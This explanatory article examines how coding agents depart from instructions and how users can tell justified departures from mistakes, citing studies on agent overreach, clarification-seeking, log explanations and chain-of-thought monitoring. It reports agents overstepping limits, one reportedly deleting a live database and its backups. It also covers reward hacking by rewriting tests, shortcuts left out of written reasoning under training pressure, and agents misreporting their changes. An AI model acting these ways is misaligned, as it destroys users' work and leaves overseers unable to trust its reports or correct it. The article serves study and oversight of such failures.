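| The unusual fact | "Section 4.2 of the returns specification allows returns on day 30, but the test expects a refusal." | The agent couldn't find the bug |
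| The choice made | "I left the code and the test unchanged, so the test still fails." | The agent may have changed something else |
| How to reverse it | "If the test is right, I can change the limit from 30 days to 29." | The agent refuses to do the work |

The firefighting drone's message contained only the norm and the unusual fact. A coding agent needs to add the other two parts because the developer did not watch it work.

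The developer may know that the specification is out of date, perhaps because the shop shortened its return period last month and somebody updated only the test. The agent could not have learned this from the files, so it should leave the final decision to the developer. This fits OpenAI's rules, which give no authority to text that a model reads through a tool unless the user or someone else with authority grants it. The specification is evidence of what the developer wants, but it does not override the developer's instructions.

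### Departures from instructions in everyday work

Coding agents often depart from their instructions. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify about 43,000 sessions from five weeks of ordinary work at Meta. The agent failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of sessions and made changes nobody had requested in 6.62%, though some sessions may have had both problems. The researchers wanted at least 80% of the classifier's detections to be correct, so these figures probably include some false alarms.

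They also include departures that may have been justified. Nanda and colleagues count any deviation from the user's original requirements as "specification drift", so their classifier might well have flagged the agent that left the failing test alone.

Wink is a system that corrects agents as they work. In one example, a user asked for a code review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code itself. Wink told the agent to use the tool, and it did. After a single correction for specification drift, agents recovered in about 88% of sessions, as judged by another language model.

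Users cannot see these corrections, so an agent may suddenly switch approaches for no visible reason. If the agent had a good reason to depart from its instructions, the correction could also push it back toward the wrong result.

### Acting on the wrong target or doing too much

In other cases the agent has overreached, and the user is right to object. Ji and colleagues measured overreach in a July 2026 study, for which they created 69 tasks in software operations, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of work on the code), rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task had one correct, limited action.

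The researchers then produced 32 versions of each request, which varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared or live systems. One version might give a branch's full name, while another might ask the agent to delete "the old one".

The agents worked in isolated test environments and did not have to ask for permission. A program compared each environment before and after the run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than necessary. The table counts either mistake as overstepping.

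| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped, share of all runs | Overstepped, share of runs with an action | Asked the user, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
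| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

When the agents acted, they overstepped more than half the time. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in nearly half of all its runs because it acted so often. When it did act, it was no more likely to overstep than the others.

Vague descriptions of the target caused the most errors. When the request identified a unique target, agents that acted changed something else in 9.6% of runs. With the vaguest descriptions, this rose to 75.1%, and the share of actions that were entirely correct fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. In the logs, agents picked a plausible target from the context instead of checking which one the user meant. Unclear wording about the action caused fewer errors, because an agent that knew the target could often work out what to do.

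The potential damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64.0% when it would affect shared or live systems and could not be undone.

These rates do not predict how often agents overstep at work, because most of the requests were deliberately vague and the agents had no human approval step. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, well behind the best ones now available. But the problem also occurs outside experiments. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provided a system that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent that was reportedly working on a test version of the system deleted the company's live database and its backups, a loss that explaining the action afterward could not have prevented.

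### When to ask first

As with interrupting a supervisor, an agent should ask a question if the expected harm from a wrong guess is greater than the disruption from asking.

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time and restoring a wrongly deleted branch takes an hour. At the wrong-target rates in Ji and colleagues' experiment, guessing from the vaguest description would waste an average of 0.751 × 60 = 45 minutes. Guessing from a description that uniquely identifies the target would still waste an average of 0.096 × 60 = 5.8 minutes, so the agent should ask in both cases. If restoring the branch took only five minutes, the averages would be 3.8 and 0.5 minutes, and the agent should ask only in the first case.

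Under this rule, agents would ask more often when a mistake could do more damage. In the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked only slightly more often in high-risk runs (47.1%) than in low-risk ones (42.0%). Vague targets led to more questions. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because a vague target raises a question with a clear answer, such as which of three branches the user means, while high stakes do not indicate a missing fact. An agent could still ask for confirmation, for instance by naming the database it is about to delete and noting that the database is live.

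The harness also seems to affect how often agents ask. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's harness, but in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it, but they did not test this separately.

To decide when to ask, an agent needs to separate doubts about its action from doubts about the request. A single confidence score would mix the two. In the failing-test example, the agent could be almost certain it can make the test pass but very unsure whether the developer would want that.

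Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model give two numbers at each step. One is its confidence that the next action will help complete the task. The other rates the request from 0 if it is complete to 1 if it lacks critical details. When the second number reaches a set threshold, the agent asks the user for clarification instead of acting.

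Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. Matsnev measured success with F1, which is high only if most of the agent's questions are necessary and it asks about most of the incomplete requests. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 73% higher than with a method that used a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with one that also kept a record of earlier scores. The method depends on the model's judgment of its own uncertainty, and Matsnev notes that agents tend to be overconfident.

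Too many questions, like needless messages, can wear down a user's attention. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic introduced a more automatic mode partly because of this fatigue. Ji and colleagues recommend letting agents work alone when a task affects a single, limited object, but involving a person when a change could affect shared systems. They also suggest that the operating system block dangerous commands until someone confirms them, so that safety does not depend on the model requesting permission.

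### Developers' rules and products

OpenAI's rules from October 2025 cover several of these points, mostly in general terms. If a model cannot carry out an instruction, it should "be explicit about this", then follow the remaining instructions or refuse if it can't proceed. It should "take extra care" with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". To illustrate a misunderstanding, OpenAI describes a user who asks a model to clean up their desktop and loses all their files.

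The agent that leaves a failing test alone is in a slightly different position, because it could carry out the instruction but suspects the instruction is mistaken. Under OpenAI's rules, such an instruction does not apply. Here too, the developer needs a clear statement, because a test that still fails looks the same whether the agent could not fix it or chose not to.

In *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves rather than ask about everything, while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". This can be difficult. In Ji and colleagues' results, the agents did worst when they had to fill in a missing target. An August 2026 update to the spec, which OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes*, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". However, rules do not guarantee behavior, and OpenAI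 acknowledged in the 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow them.

The table above allows a rough comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic. When each company's small model ran in that company's own harness, Anthropic's agent asked the user more often than OpenAI's (44.5% vs. 31.8% of runs) and overstepped less often when it acted (55.8% vs. 67.8%). Claude Haiku 4.5 also asked fairly often in OpenCode, so its higher rate probably comes mostly from the model rather than from Claude Code. The companies' larger models could behave differently.

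### Turning an agent's log into an explanation

The harness usually keeps a log of the agent's messages, commands and errors. Users could read it to find out what happened, but it can run to hundreds of lines. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, March 2026) presents a system that turns these logs into reports. Each report contains a diagram of the agent's steps, a written explanation of what went wrong and recommendations for fixing it.

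Joshi tested the reports on 10 software developers and 10 people in other roles, such as product management and design. Each participant looked at three different failures: one with only the log, one with the log and an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with the full report.

| Measure | Group | Log only | Log and chatbot | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to understand the failure | Developers | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
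| | Others | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy in identifying the cause | Developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| | Others | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Quality of the proposed fix (1–5) | Developers | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| | Others | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Confidence in understanding (1–7) | Developers | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| | Others | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Non-developers with the full report identified causes more accurately than developers with a chatbot's help. Because the chatbot also helped a great deal, much of the benefit comes from having any explanation at all.

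The scores for proposed fixes are less impressive than they look, because the report already contained recommendations that participants could repeat. The failures may also have been unusually easy to explain. The agent was working on short programming problems, and it had run out of attempts in 18 of the 32 failures that Joshi collected. Joshi had deliberately limited some runs to one or two attempts.

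The system identified the type of failure correctly in 26 of the 32 cases. In the other six, a report based on its answer could have pointed to the wrong cause. The study did not test whether people would notice such errors. The rise in confidence could make them less likely to notice, because people readily rely on explanations.

All of the cases were real failures. A system designed to find a failure in every log might classify the agent's decision to leave the failing test alone as a misunderstanding of the request. To explain a correct but surprising action, the system would need a category for instructions the agent had good reason not to follow.

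### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An agent that blames the test may have found a real contradiction, or it may be making an excuse for failing to fix the code. *Reward hacking* is the use of shortcuts that earn a model a good score without doing the task as intended. A typical example is rewriting a test so that it passes. But the same edit could also be an honest correction of a faulty test, so an observer cannot tell from the edit alone why the agent made it.

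Reading the model's written reasoning can help observers tell them apart. In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. They found that this could be far more effective at catching reward hacking than checking only actions and outputs. So a model's reasoning at least sometimes contains a motive that its work does not show.

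If an agent's reasoning reveals bad behavior, developers may want to penalize that reasoning during training. The OpenAI researchers found that including a monitor of the reasoning in training could produce more capable and better-behaved agents, as long as the training pressure was low.

Google analyzed a small training run it had already completed to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%.

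If those signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took about 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have missed the increase and thought the model was improving.

In a similar run, Google hid the reasoning from the training process, and the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first run. That first run was small and not part of any production model, so its percentages do not measure how often Gemini 4 Argon leaves out its reasons.

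Some models also have considerable control over what their reasoning contains. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that Gemini models generally have more than OpenAI's. Reasoning that shows no sign of a shortcut is therefore less reassuring, although this control does not mean that the models hide their reasons.

Users have even less information than researchers. OpenAI withholds the full chain of thought partly because it may contain content that breaks the company's rules, and partly for competitive reasons. Users instead read a separately written summary, which can leave out a shortcut that appears in the reasoning. Google's figures cover only the reasoning, so they do not show how often a model would disclose a shortcut to a user.

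A user can still check some reasons without knowing the agent's motives. In the failing-test example, the developer can check whether section 4.2 of the specification allows returns on day 30. If it does, the specification contradicts the test, whatever led the agent to leave the code alone. The harness could also list every changed file, using a before-and-after comparison like the one in Ji and colleagues' experiment. If the agent reports that it changed nothing but the list includes the test file, the developer knows not to rely on the agent's report.
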